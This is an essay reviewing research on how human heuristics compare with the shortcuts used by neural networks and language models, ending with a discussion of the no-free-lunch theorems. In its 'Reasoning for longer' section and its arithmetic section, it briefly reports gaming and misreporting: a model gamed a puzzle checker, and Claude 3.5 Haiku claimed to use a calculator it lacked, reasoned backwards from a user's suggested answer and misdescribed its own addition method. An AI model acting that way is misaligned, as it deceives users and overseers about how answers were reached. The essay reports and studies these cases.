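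In a third test, people and GPT-4 read a story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. GPT-4 solved all 18 problems when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second, while people got 78% right in either order. Rewording the correct story so that its sentences no longer resembled those of the original lowered accuracy from 86% to 72% for GPT-4 and from 78% to 70% for people. So people also seem to have relied on superficial similarity, perhaps less than GPT-4 did, although 18 problems are too few to be sure.

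Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reply that language models can also solve problems with altered alphabets. According to Lewis and Mitchell, Webb and colleagues attribute the failures to difficulty with counting. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run programs, which it used to convert letters to their positions in the new alphabet. It then matched or exceeded people on several types of problem, but did less well at sorting letters or repairing a sequence.

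Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to count to solve these problems. To find the letter after *l* in a new alphabet, a person only has to look at the next letter, and GPT-4 could almost always do this when asked directly. If they are right, the program solved the problems by a different procedure from the one people use, and a matching score would not show the difference. The models are from 2022 and 2023 and answered without reasoning step by step, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

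### Right answers from other rules

Newer models have caught up with people on some abstract puzzles, but they don't always use the same rules. The ConceptARC puzzles test simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse than people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of the grids correctly, compared with 73% for people.

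Beger and colleagues also compared the rules that people and models gave for their answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was instead to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. In other puzzles, an unintended rule happened to give the right answer.

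About 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of people's correct grids came with no rule or one too unclear to classify. If the rules for these grids were like the rest, the human figure would be about 9%. If they were all unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3.

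The comparison is also unequal because people saw pictures, while the models received tables in which numbers stood for colours. The designers chose the numbers arbitrarily, but nothing in the tables indicates this, so a rule based on them somewhat resembles the rats' use of smell in the maze. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also use such rules if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this. When o3 received pictures instead, it got only 6% of the grids right, or 29% if it could run programs. When it could run programs, it gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it sometimes understood the change but couldn't carry it out.

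A model's stated rule may differ from the procedure it used, but Beger and colleagues found that the rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases they checked. However, when each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the cases the researchers could compare. A model may therefore have no single rule for a puzzle to compare with a person's.

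Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested more recent models on 1,600 new puzzles based on the same ideas. The models had published weights and were not the most capable ones available. Each puzzle had ten test grids, so a rule that worked by luck on one grid would probably fail on another. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

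If a model either applied the intended rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, getting 63% of grids right would mean getting all ten right on 63% of puzzles. The actual share is much lower, which suggests that models often find rules that work on only some grids. But mistakes in applying the intended rule could also lower it. A model that had found the rule but made a mistake on 10% of grids would get all ten right on only 35% of puzzles.

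Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations even when their rules and contents were quite different. Puzzles about the same idea, such as "inside and outside", didn't group together as clearly. This suggests that the models form abstractions, but not always the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind.

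### Irrelevant instructions

All of these experiments changed the problem. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) instead changed the instructions that came before it, looking for ones unrelated to the task that still affected the answers. A language model wrote candidate instructions about matters such as tone, ritual or an imaginary character, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The researchers tested the rest, kept the most effective and had the model write variations on them.

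Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, averaged 73% on seven tests with the instructions found for each test. It averaged 60% with the best general-purpose instructions, which tell a model how to approach a problem, and 68% with instructions that another program had optimised for each test. On a set of difficult science questions, instructions that were mostly meaningless characters worked as well as readable ones.

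Other instructions made the same model choose the first option for 99.7% of the science questions, compared with 92% when the researchers directly told it to. The researchers found the other instructions by asking for texts about coming first, so the content wasn't entirely unrelated to the behaviour.

People are susceptible to irrelevant information too. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number before they estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. But we can at least describe how the number affects the estimate, which moves towards it. Nobody has shown that a paragraph of meaningless characters improves people's answers to science questions. Batorski and colleagues tested no people, and their search would be hard to run on a person,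 who would remember the questions from one attempt to the next.

The instructions that worked for one model mostly did much less for others. One set raised the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 to 90% on school arithmetic problems but left Qwen3.5-0.8B at 38%, compared with the 53% it reached with other instructions. The errors in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, by contrast, were similar across dozens of models. This difference would make sense if the shared errors came from the human text that all the models learn from, and the effects of irrelevant instructions came from chance details of a particular model's training.

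### Rock, paper, scissors

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play the same multi-round games that people had played in earlier experiments.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People cooperated 9% of the time when they knew there would be only one round, and 38% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. The models also cooperated more when further rounds were likely.

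In rock-paper-scissors, a player should be unpredictable, but people tend to repeat a move that has won and to switch after a loss. Zheng and colleagues found that the result of one round affected the next move for 36 of 90 people (40%) and in 63 of 126 runs by models (50%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A larger difference appeared when people and models played against two simple programs. After each round with a winner, one program plays the move that just won, no matter who played it, and the other plays the move that just lost. The table shows average wins minus losses, along with the scores that two fixed habits would produce.

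| Player | Against the program that plays the last winning move | Against the program that plays the last losing move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| Someone who always copies the last winning move | Ties | Wins |
| Someone who always plays what beats the last winning move | Wins | Loses |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models use human-like rules but apply them more rigidly and adapt less. The lower half of the table suggests a less flattering explanation of the human result. People who keep a winning move and copy their opponent's move after a loss will beat the program that plays the last losing move, even if they don't notice its pattern. The models' results are what one would expect from a player who tends to expect the last winning move and counter it. People and models may have had different habits that each suited one opponent.

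That doesn't fully justify the models' play. Against the program that plays the last losing move, DeepSeek-R1 lost on average about 20 more rounds than it won. Even if the habit was sensible at first, a player tracking the results should have noticed that something was wrong.

### Matching choices without the task

People and models share some errors but not others. Even if their errors matched much more closely, they might still use different procedures, as the dispute over a model called Centaur illustrates.

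In *Nature* in 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that they had trained further on about 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Binz and colleagues regard it as a step towards a single theory of human cognition.

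Two critics, Wei Liu and Nai Ding, tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments to do this. In one condition, they removed the task description and left little more than the record of a participant's choices. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the same letter. A model that simulated a participant would have obeyed the order and so predicted the original participants' choices poorly. Centaur's predictions got worse, but on some tasks they were still better than those of psychological models designed for the purpose.

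Centaur may have learned a shortcut that predicts people's next choice from patterns in their earlier ones. Someone who has pressed the same key eight times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. The usual test uses new participants in familiar experiments, and the shortcut works there because they have similar habits. It fails when new instructions would lead people to choose differently. The original instructions did improve Centaur's predictions, so the criticism doesn't show that it always ignores the task. But Centaur could have passed the usual test partly by using this shortcut.

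## How a shortcut is chosen and when it is dropped

One proposed difference between people and models is why they have their rules, and it would remain even if both followed identical rules and made identical errors. On this view, people use heuristics because they save effort, while networks have shortcuts because those shortcuts predicted well in training. Someone who picks the city with the familiar name avoids having to recall anything else about the two cities. A network that detects cows by the grass saves no computation, because it does the same arithmetic on every picture, whatever rule its weights encode. A language model also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes.

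If people use a heuristic because it saves effort, they should drop it when the stakes rise or when they have more time to think. If a network uses a shortcut because it predicts well, the network should drop it when the training data contain a better predictor, and higher stakes should make no difference.

### Payoff minus the cost of time

Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, turn the idea behind resource rationality into a formula for choosing between strategies. The value of using strategy s on problem i is approximately

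value(s, i) = E[R | s, i] − E[TC(T) | s, i],

where R is the reward, T is the time the strategy takes, TC(T) is what that time would have been worth in other uses, and E stands for the expected value. The best choice is the strategy with the highest value.

Suppose a quiz contestant has to say which of two cities is larger, and she knows several facts about each. She can use the take-the-best heuristic and go by the most informative fact that distinguishes them. This takes 5 seconds and is right 80% of the time. Or she can weigh everything she knows, which takes 65 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Her time is worth a penny a second.

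| Prize for a right answer | Value of using one fact | Value of weighing all the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £2 | 0.80 × £2 − £0.05 = £1.55 | 0.95 × £2 − £0.65 = £1.25 |
| £10 | 0.80 × £10 − £0.05 = £7.95 | 0.95 × £10 − £0.65 = £8.85 |

She should use the heuristic when the prize is £2 and drop it when the prize is £10. Dropping it takes an extra minute, which is worth 60p to her, and raises her chance of winning by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the prize is more than £0.60 ÷ 0.15 = £4. If her time were worth twice as much, the prize would have to be more than £8.

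Using the formula still requires specifying an environment, because the 80% and 95% figures hold only for certain cities and facts. If the facts had weights of 4, 2 and 1, as in the example of cities A and B, both strategies would always pick the same city, and no prize would justify the extra minute.

People do seem to adjust their strategies in roughly this way. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 1988 experiment by Payne, Bettman and Johnson in which people chose among four gambles and had to click on each payoff to see it. When they were limited to 15 seconds, they spent more of their time on the payoffs for the most probable outcome. They did the same when one outcome was much more probable than the others, and they made these changes without feedback on how well they were doing.

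Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people choose a strategy for each problem or settle on one that works well on average. They asked 120 people to act as bankers and decide 30 times which of two companies should get a loan, based on six ratings of known reliability. Take-the-best and a weighted sum of the ratings gave opposite answers for every pair, and each was right half of the time. Anyone who stuck to one of these strategies, or picked between them at random, would have been right 50% of the time, but the participants were right 64.6% of the time.

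Participants didn't measurably improve over the 30 decisions, so they must already have had the skill. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that they might instead have used a single, more complex strategy that suits both kinds of problem. Participants also did worse on the problems where take-the-best was the right strategy. If they had erred mainly to save effort, they would have done worse on the problems that required the weighted sum.

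### Features people don't learn

In the loan experiment, the strategies were simple and the researchers stated how reliable each rating was. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested what happens when people have to discover a predictive feature themselves and the feature is hard to use.

Their pictures showed figures with five bars made of small coloured patches. The figures fell into five categories, so a guess had a 20% chance of being right. The arrangement of the bars, which the researchers call the figure's shape, indicated the category. So did a second feature, which was the colour of one bar, the position and colour of one patch, or the average size of the patches, depending on the experiment. In each experiment, 25 participants saw each picture for one second, chose a category and then learned the right answer.

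In the most revealing version, the shape indicated the category in only 80% of the training pictures, while the other feature did so in all of them. Someone who went by shape and guessed when there was none would have been right 84% of the time, but could have been right every time by using the other feature. Malhotra and colleagues then tested people on pictures that had only one of the two features. People did well with the shape alone but scored between 18% and 24% with the other feature alone, no better than guessing. An image network, by contrast, was highly accurate with the more predictive feature and, in most of the experiments, close to chance with the shape.

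People took account of how well a feature predicted. When the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, 13 of 25 people relied on it when it was as informative as the shape, and 18 of 25 when it was more informative. But they apparently couldn't learn features that required close attention to one part of the figure. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape, leaving people only such features to go by.

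| Only feature that predicts the category | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Colour of the whole figure | 99% |
| Average size of the patches | 52% |
| Colour of one bar | 21% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17% |

The network learned all four. Poor eyesight can't explain why people failed, because people in a pilot study could remember a patch's position to within about a quarter of its width. In another experiment, the researchers told people which feature to use, showed them examples, let them see each picture for three seconds and offered a larger bonus. Those who had to use one bar or one patch still did no better than chance, though each group had only ten people.

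Malhotra and colleagues suspect that people are limited by memory. A person has to remember the colours of all five bars and compare them with those of earlier figures in the same category to find out which bar's colour matters. A network has no comparable difficulty. They cite an image network that learned to sort pictures of random static into a thousand arbitrary categories, with as many pictures as there are photographs in a standard training set.

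This is good evidence that effort affects people's rules in a way it doesn't affect a network's. But it affected them during learning, before they could save effort on a particular decision. The effort the better rule required seems to have kept people from learning it at all. People's heuristics are therefore also selected during learning, partly by the limits of memory.

The network also got more practice than the participants. Participants saw 300 training pictures in the main experiments, while the network went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until its accuracy stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to the better feature with much more training, but no participant switched features during the experiment. They kept using a feature as long as it worked well enough, which looks like what Simon called satisficing.

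### What training finds easy

Defenders of the comparison between people and models can reply that training favours rules that are easy to learn as well as rules that predict well. Malhotra and colleagues' own results support this reply. When shape and the other feature both predicted perfectly, a program that made the best statistical use of the training pictures learned both, but the network relied mostly on the other feature. Predictive success therefore can't explain the network's preference. Malhotra and colleagues also cite Shah and colleagues, who found that image networks learn simple features and ignore more complex ones.

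So some rules are harder to learn than others for both networks and people, but the hard rules differ. The network easily learned to use the position of a single patch, which people apparently couldn't learn, at least in the time they had. The demands also arise at different times. A rule that is easy to learn during training doesn't necessarily take less computation afterwards, and a network that has learned it can't save computation by using it. A person who weighs up all the facts about two cities has to make that effort again for the next pair.

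The origin of a person's or a network's preference might matter less than how well it resists change. People may prefer shape because they have spent a lifetime seeing objects whose shape is the best clue to what they are. To give the network a similar background, Malhotra and colleagues used a version that earlier researchers had trained on pictures designed to make it rely on shape. It still switched to the other feature when that was more predictive, even when only the last of its 50 layers could change. One round of training is much less than a lifetime of experience, but the network lost its preference under conditions in which people kept theirs.

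### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is useful for comparing how people and models choose procedures because each problem has a clear correct answer and several ways to reach it. A child who knows that 5 + 5 is 10 can recall it, but may have to count up from 9 to find 9 + 6. In Lieder and Griffiths' terms, recall is the better choice if memory is reliable, because it takes almost no time. If memory is unreliable, counting may be worth the extra seconds. Shrager and Siegler's 1998 model of how children choose between strategies assumes that they learn how well each strategy works overall and on particular types of problem. As children practice, they rely less on counting and more on recall.

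Most adults work out 36 + 59 by recalling that 6 + 9 is 15, carrying the one and adding the tens, though some notice that they can add 60 and subtract 1. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku follows two paths at once. One uses the lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60 to get a rough sum, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

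This procedure gives the right answer as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A person who forgot to carry the one would also answer 85, so we couldn't tell from the error which procedure had produced it.

Asking Claude how it added two numbers doesn't reveal its method, since it said it had carried the one when it had not. Anthropic researchers attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways.

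The component that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation from the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year volume 36 was published. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The component works like a memorised fact, but the model can use it whatever the numbers refer to.

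Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a larger and less orderly collection of rules in the neurons, or individual units, of Llama3-8B. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of numbers in that range. Another might respond because 226 is even. Many such contributions add up to make 158 the most probable answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

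About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the model's accuracy, and 91% of these neurons fitted at least one of the types of rule the researchers had defined. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from an average of 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems.

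Each of these rules is a heuristic because it ignores most of the information in the problem, but the full set of rules is not necessarily a heuristic. Suppose one rule narrows the result to between 150 and 180, another to between 140 and 165, and a third to numbers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three. If the rules were completely reliable, the model would subtract perfectly without following any procedure taught in school. Llama3-8B does make mistakes, but apparently not because too few rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

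Nikankin and colleagues also looked at versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during its training. By the time it was any good at arithmetic, it already relied on rules like these, and further training added more rules without replacing them with something more systematic. They suggest that models may get stuck with the simple strategies they learn early. A child who moves from counting to recall goes in a different direction, from a slow procedure that always works to remembering the answers to particular sums.

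One reason for the difference might be how the text is split into tokens. Llama3-8B's tokenizer turns any whole number up to 1,000 into a single token, so the model doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method requires. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes digits one by one might work differently.

More recent work has found more orderly computation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model, works out which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one layer compute such sums for months and for other tasks.

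*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's account of its own work, reports that groups of neurons compute different remainders at the same time. For 6 + 8, one group finds the remainder after division by 2, which is 0, and others find the remainders after division by 5 and by 10, which are both 4. These remainders alone can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the model must also represent the number's approximate size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) likewise reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add by moving along it.

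These findings conflict less than their names suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as one of a bag of heuristics or as part of a system for computing remainders. The disagreement is about how much of the model's arithmetic that system explains. Nikankin and colleagues consider such features only part of the mechanism, and Goodfire calls its own account incomplete because its researchers had to amplify the signals far beyond their normal strength to change the model's answers.

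A model can have a general method of adding and still give wrong answers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers every question about months when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% when sums go up to 96. Further training made its internal representations of the sums more distinct, which suggests that the model already had the method, but it was too imprecise for larger numbers.

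In all of these cases, the model's rules all contribute to the answer at once, and they take the same time whether the problem is easy or hard. The model does not choose between strategies the way a child chooses between recalling an answer and counting.

### A ranking nobody asked for

People can also put effort into making later decisions easier. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught 72 people an invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by chess skill. The participants never saw the ranking and learned only to judge statements about neighbours in it, such as "Einstein is better than Lincoln". For each pair, the same name always came first. Later they also judged statements with the names reversed and statements about people further apart in the ranking.

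The 54 people who had learned the original statements well enough averaged 90% on this test when Einstein ranked above Presley, and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. Han and McClelland also further trained three open language models on the same statements. The models got every original statement right but averaged only 79% and 73% on the test. With the names reversed, they did no better than chance.

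The models remembered the statements better than people did, so memory can't explain why the models did worse on the test. Han and McClelland attribute the difference to what people did with the statements. Of the 54 people, 37 said they had relied heavily on a mental ranking during the test, although nobody had told them to make one. These 37 were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others and took about equally long over every kind of question. The others took longer when the names were reversed or when they had to combine two statements. The response times therefore support people's accounts of their strategies, whereas no such evidence supports Claude's account of carrying the one.

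Making a ranking takes effort during learning, but saves more over a test of 80 questions. A model can benefit from a ranking too. Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the finished ranking in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the original statements, the models did better than after further training but still worse than people, even when the models could reason in writing before answering.

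The comparison favours people in some respects. Han and McClelland excluded the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the statements, and the rest could think about the statements between questions. The models' further training only adjusted their weights so that they would answer "true" or "false". They couldn't write down a ranking and learn from it. The models were also from 2023 and 2024. If a newer system made notes on what it was learning and then trained on them, it might do what the best participants did. The difference between people and models would then lie in how they learned, and engineers could remove it.

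### Reasoning for longer

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can vary how much computation it uses, because each additional token requires another pass through the network. This weakens the claim that models never save effort when making a decision. But showing that they do something comparable to what people do would require evidence that they write more when a problem requires it.

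There is some evidence that language models write more when a question takes more reasoning. When Llama 3.1 70B had the finished ranking in its prompt, it wrote about the same amount for every question. When it had only the separate statements it needed, it wrote more for questions that involved more steps. People's response times also depended on whether they had a ranking to consult, though Han and McClelland note that the details differed. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning for the everyday questions that people more often got wrong.

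However, the length of the reasoning doesn't show what the model used it for. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, GPT-5-mini gamed the checker more often at higher effort. The Anthropic researchers found a similar problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute without a tool. In one case, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers saw no sign of any real calculation inside the network. In another, the user suggested an answer, and Claude worked backwards from it to find steps that led to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. But when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation it described.

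The formula for choosing strategies weighs expected reward against time, and longer reasoning on harder problems might reflect only the reward. If training rewards only right answers, it encourages a model to write more whenever that helps, but not to stop when the benefit is small. The model would take time into account only if the developers had penalized length in training, or if it had learned from human text when people consider a question worth the effort. One could test this by giving a model the same problem with different prizes and different penalties per token. The quiz contestant should think more for a prize of £10 than for one of £2, even though the question is no harder.

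### The cost of choosing

Choosing a strategy takes time too. With a prize of £2, the contestant gains 30p by using one fact instead of weighing them all, but she loses that 30p if she spends 30 seconds working out which strategy is better. She could first consider whether the choice is worth thinking about, but that would also take time, and so on.

Finding the best possible sequence of computations is a hard planning problem. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) reduce it to a single choice among a few complete strategies. They assume that people learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and speed from a few features they can see at a glance. The contestant wouldn't have to calculate anything if she had learned from experience that small prizes aren't worth a minute's thought.

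Researchers tested the idea on sorting, where different methods suit different lists. A program that chose among seven methods by a list's length and how nearly sorted it already was reached 88% of the highest possible speed, including the time spent choosing. Programs based on earlier theories of how people choose strategies never got above 30%. The researchers then taught 100 people two ways of sorting. One was faster for short or nearly sorted lists, and the other for long lists in nearly reverse order. People quickly learned to choose the one that suited the list.

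In these experiments, the researchers supplied the strategies and, for some of their models, picked the features by hand. People outside the laboratory have to acquire both. Lieder and Griffiths (2017) conclude in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* that people gradually learn to use fallible heuristics more rationally, but learning when to use the heuristics one has is easier than finding a good set in the first place.

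Otworowska and colleagues (2018) and Rich and colleagues (2021) proved that assembling a set of heuristics well adapted to its environment is intractable in general. The work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish it for large problems in a practical amount of time. Thirty candidate heuristics can form about a billion different sets, and 60 can form about a billion billion. A clever method can rule out many sets without trying them, but according to the proofs, no practical method succeeds in every case.

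The proofs that a good set of heuristics is hard to find in general are a problem for anyone who argues that people's heuristics must be good because evolution or experience selected them. Evolution and experience are ways of searching for a good set, so the proofs apply to them as much as to a computer. They also apply to the training of a network, so no one can claim that either people or networks reliably end up with the best rules they could have had. A particular environment may still be simple enough for a good set to be easy to find, or a search may find one by luck, but the only way to know is to test the rules in the environment where people or models use them.

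## Whether one shortcut can be better in every environment

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known reason to think that no rule, or method of learning rules, does best in every environment. If one did, nobody would need to test rules in each environment. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the theorem that matters most here, which concerns learning from labelled examples. Loosely, for any two learning methods, each makes fewer errors than the other on the same number of target functions, where a target function is one way of assigning a correct label to every possible input. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar result for methods that search for the best option, such as the shortest delivery route.

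### Four inputs

A very small case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are only four possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner has seen two of them, both labeled 1, and has to predict the labels of the other two. Four combinations of those labels are possible, and the table shows how many of the two predictions would be right for each.

| Correct labels of the unseen inputs | Predict 1 for both | Predict 0 for both | Predict 1, then 0 |
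| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining option, predicting 0 and then 1, also averages one correct prediction. Each unseen input has the label 1 in two of the four possibilities and 0 in the other two, so any prediction about it is right half of the time. This is true however many inputs there are and whatever labels the learner has already seen. Every method therefore averages 50% on the unseen inputs, even one that predicts the opposite of what it has seen. With more possible labels, the average is lower but still the same for every method. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives a general formula, by which every method would average 10% if there were ten possible labels.

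The average in the table treats the four possibilities as equally likely. Suppose instead that "1 and 1" has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others has a probability of 0.1. The expected scores are then

predict 1 for both: 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6

predict 0 for both: 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4

If "0 and 0" had the probability of 0.7, the two scores would swap. The learner has seen the same data in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

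The same is true of the network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location. Shape and location predicted the labels in its training pictures equally well. Averaged over every possible way of labelling new pictures, each rule would be right half the time. Preferring shape means giving more weight to the labellings in which a star is still a star after it moves.

### What the proof assumes

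The result depends on counting only errors on unseen inputs. If the two seen inputs also counted, a learner that remembered their labels would average three right answers out of four, and one that contradicted them would average one. Wolpert leaves out the seen inputs because people usually want a learner to do more than repeat what it was told. In practice, this choice often makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, consider inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where every combination is equally common. A learner trained on fewer than a million examples will so rarely be tested on an input it has already seen that the two error rates differ by at most about one in a million.

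The result also depends on how errors are penalised. The theorem holds if every wrong answer receives the same penalty. But suppose a forecaster can give any number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the correct label, which is either 0 or 1. Answering 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.25, while answering 0 or 1 gives no penalty half of the time and a penalty of 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 therefore does better, even when all target functions count equally. In a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert discusses how methods differ without any assumption about the target. The forecaster's advantage still depends on the environment, because the environment includes the penalties for answers.

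The most controversial assumption is that all target functions count equally. We first consider how far the result extends if we accept it.

### Testing the rules first

Someone who doesn't know which rule suits an environment can try several and keep the one that works best. Machine-learning researchers usually do this by cross-validation. They train each method on part of their data, test it on the rest, then repeat with the parts swapped.

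Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, cross-validation does no better than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that did worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose from the same list of favourite methods, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist takes in data and produces predictions, so each counts as a learning method and the theorem applies to both.

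For the four inputs, suppose the list contains only two rules, "always predict 1" and "always predict 0". The first is right about both seen inputs and the second is wrong about both, so the scientist who trusts the test will predict 1 for the unseen inputs, and the one who does the opposite will predict 0. As the table shows, both average one right answer out of two.

Wolpert extends the point to people's track records. Suppose Professor Smith has usually chosen better search methods than Professor Jones. On the uniform average, this is no reason to expect Smith to do better next time, even if Jones always chooses random search. Meta-induction weights methods by their past success in an attempt to get around this difficulty.

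Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues for a still broader version, a "meta-level no-free-lunch". A frame is everything an analyst settles before drawing a conclusion, such as which variables to measure and which explanations to consider. Fauriat illustrates the danger of an incomplete frame with the example of a turkey that grows more confident each morning that it will be fed, and is most confident on the morning before the holiday. Nothing was wrong with the turkey's statistics, but it had no category for being slaughtered.

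Fauriat argues that a procedure for checking whether a frame is adequate would itself be a frame, because it has to specify what to check and what counts as adequate. It could therefore leave out the very thing that matters, and so could any further procedure used to check it.

This is an argument by analogy with Wolpert's theorem, not a proof, and its conclusion is weaker. Fauriat accepts that some frames are demonstrably better than others for some problems, and denies only that a formal procedure can choose a frame without relying on an earlier choice. (The paper also discloses that Claude generated its prose, from an argument that Fauriat developed and stands by.)

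That conclusion seems right, but checking can still be useful because the second frame may not miss the same problems as the first. Researchers who tested the pneumonia classifier at new hospitals had to choose the hospitals, so they could have missed a problem that only a new type of scanner would reveal. They still found that the classifier was relying on the hospital's identity, which they couldn't have learned from more scans from the original hospitals.

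### A world of coin flips

Critics object that counting all target functions equally amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, because it is the same as letting a coin flip decide the label of every unseen input. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under this assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who described the assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All methods are, unsurprisingly, equal in such a universe. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases. A blog post, *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), reduces the theorem to the statement that nobody can learn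 from data without making assumptions.

But showing that the world isn't random in this way is not enough to justify a particular method. Suppose the two unseen inputs usually have the same label, so that "1 and 1" and "0 and 0" each have a probability of 0.4, and the two mixed pairs each have a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are far from equal, yet every prediction still gets one of the two labels right on average, because each input alone is as likely to be 0 as 1. To do better, a learner needs a regularity that connects the inputs it has seen with those it hasn't, and a method that suits that regularity.

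Wolpert concluded in 1996 that anyone who recommends a method has to show that the actual weighting of the target functions favours it. He also argued that a uniform weighting is typical rather than extreme, because as many weightings favour one method as favour another.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument has the same problem, because it treats all the weightings as equally likely, and Wolpert has given no reason for that either. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning situations. If the probabilities are someone's degrees of belief, we need to know why that person should hold them. If they are physical chances, we need an account of the process that generates learning situations, and nobody has one. They think it is up to Wolpert to justify the uniform average.

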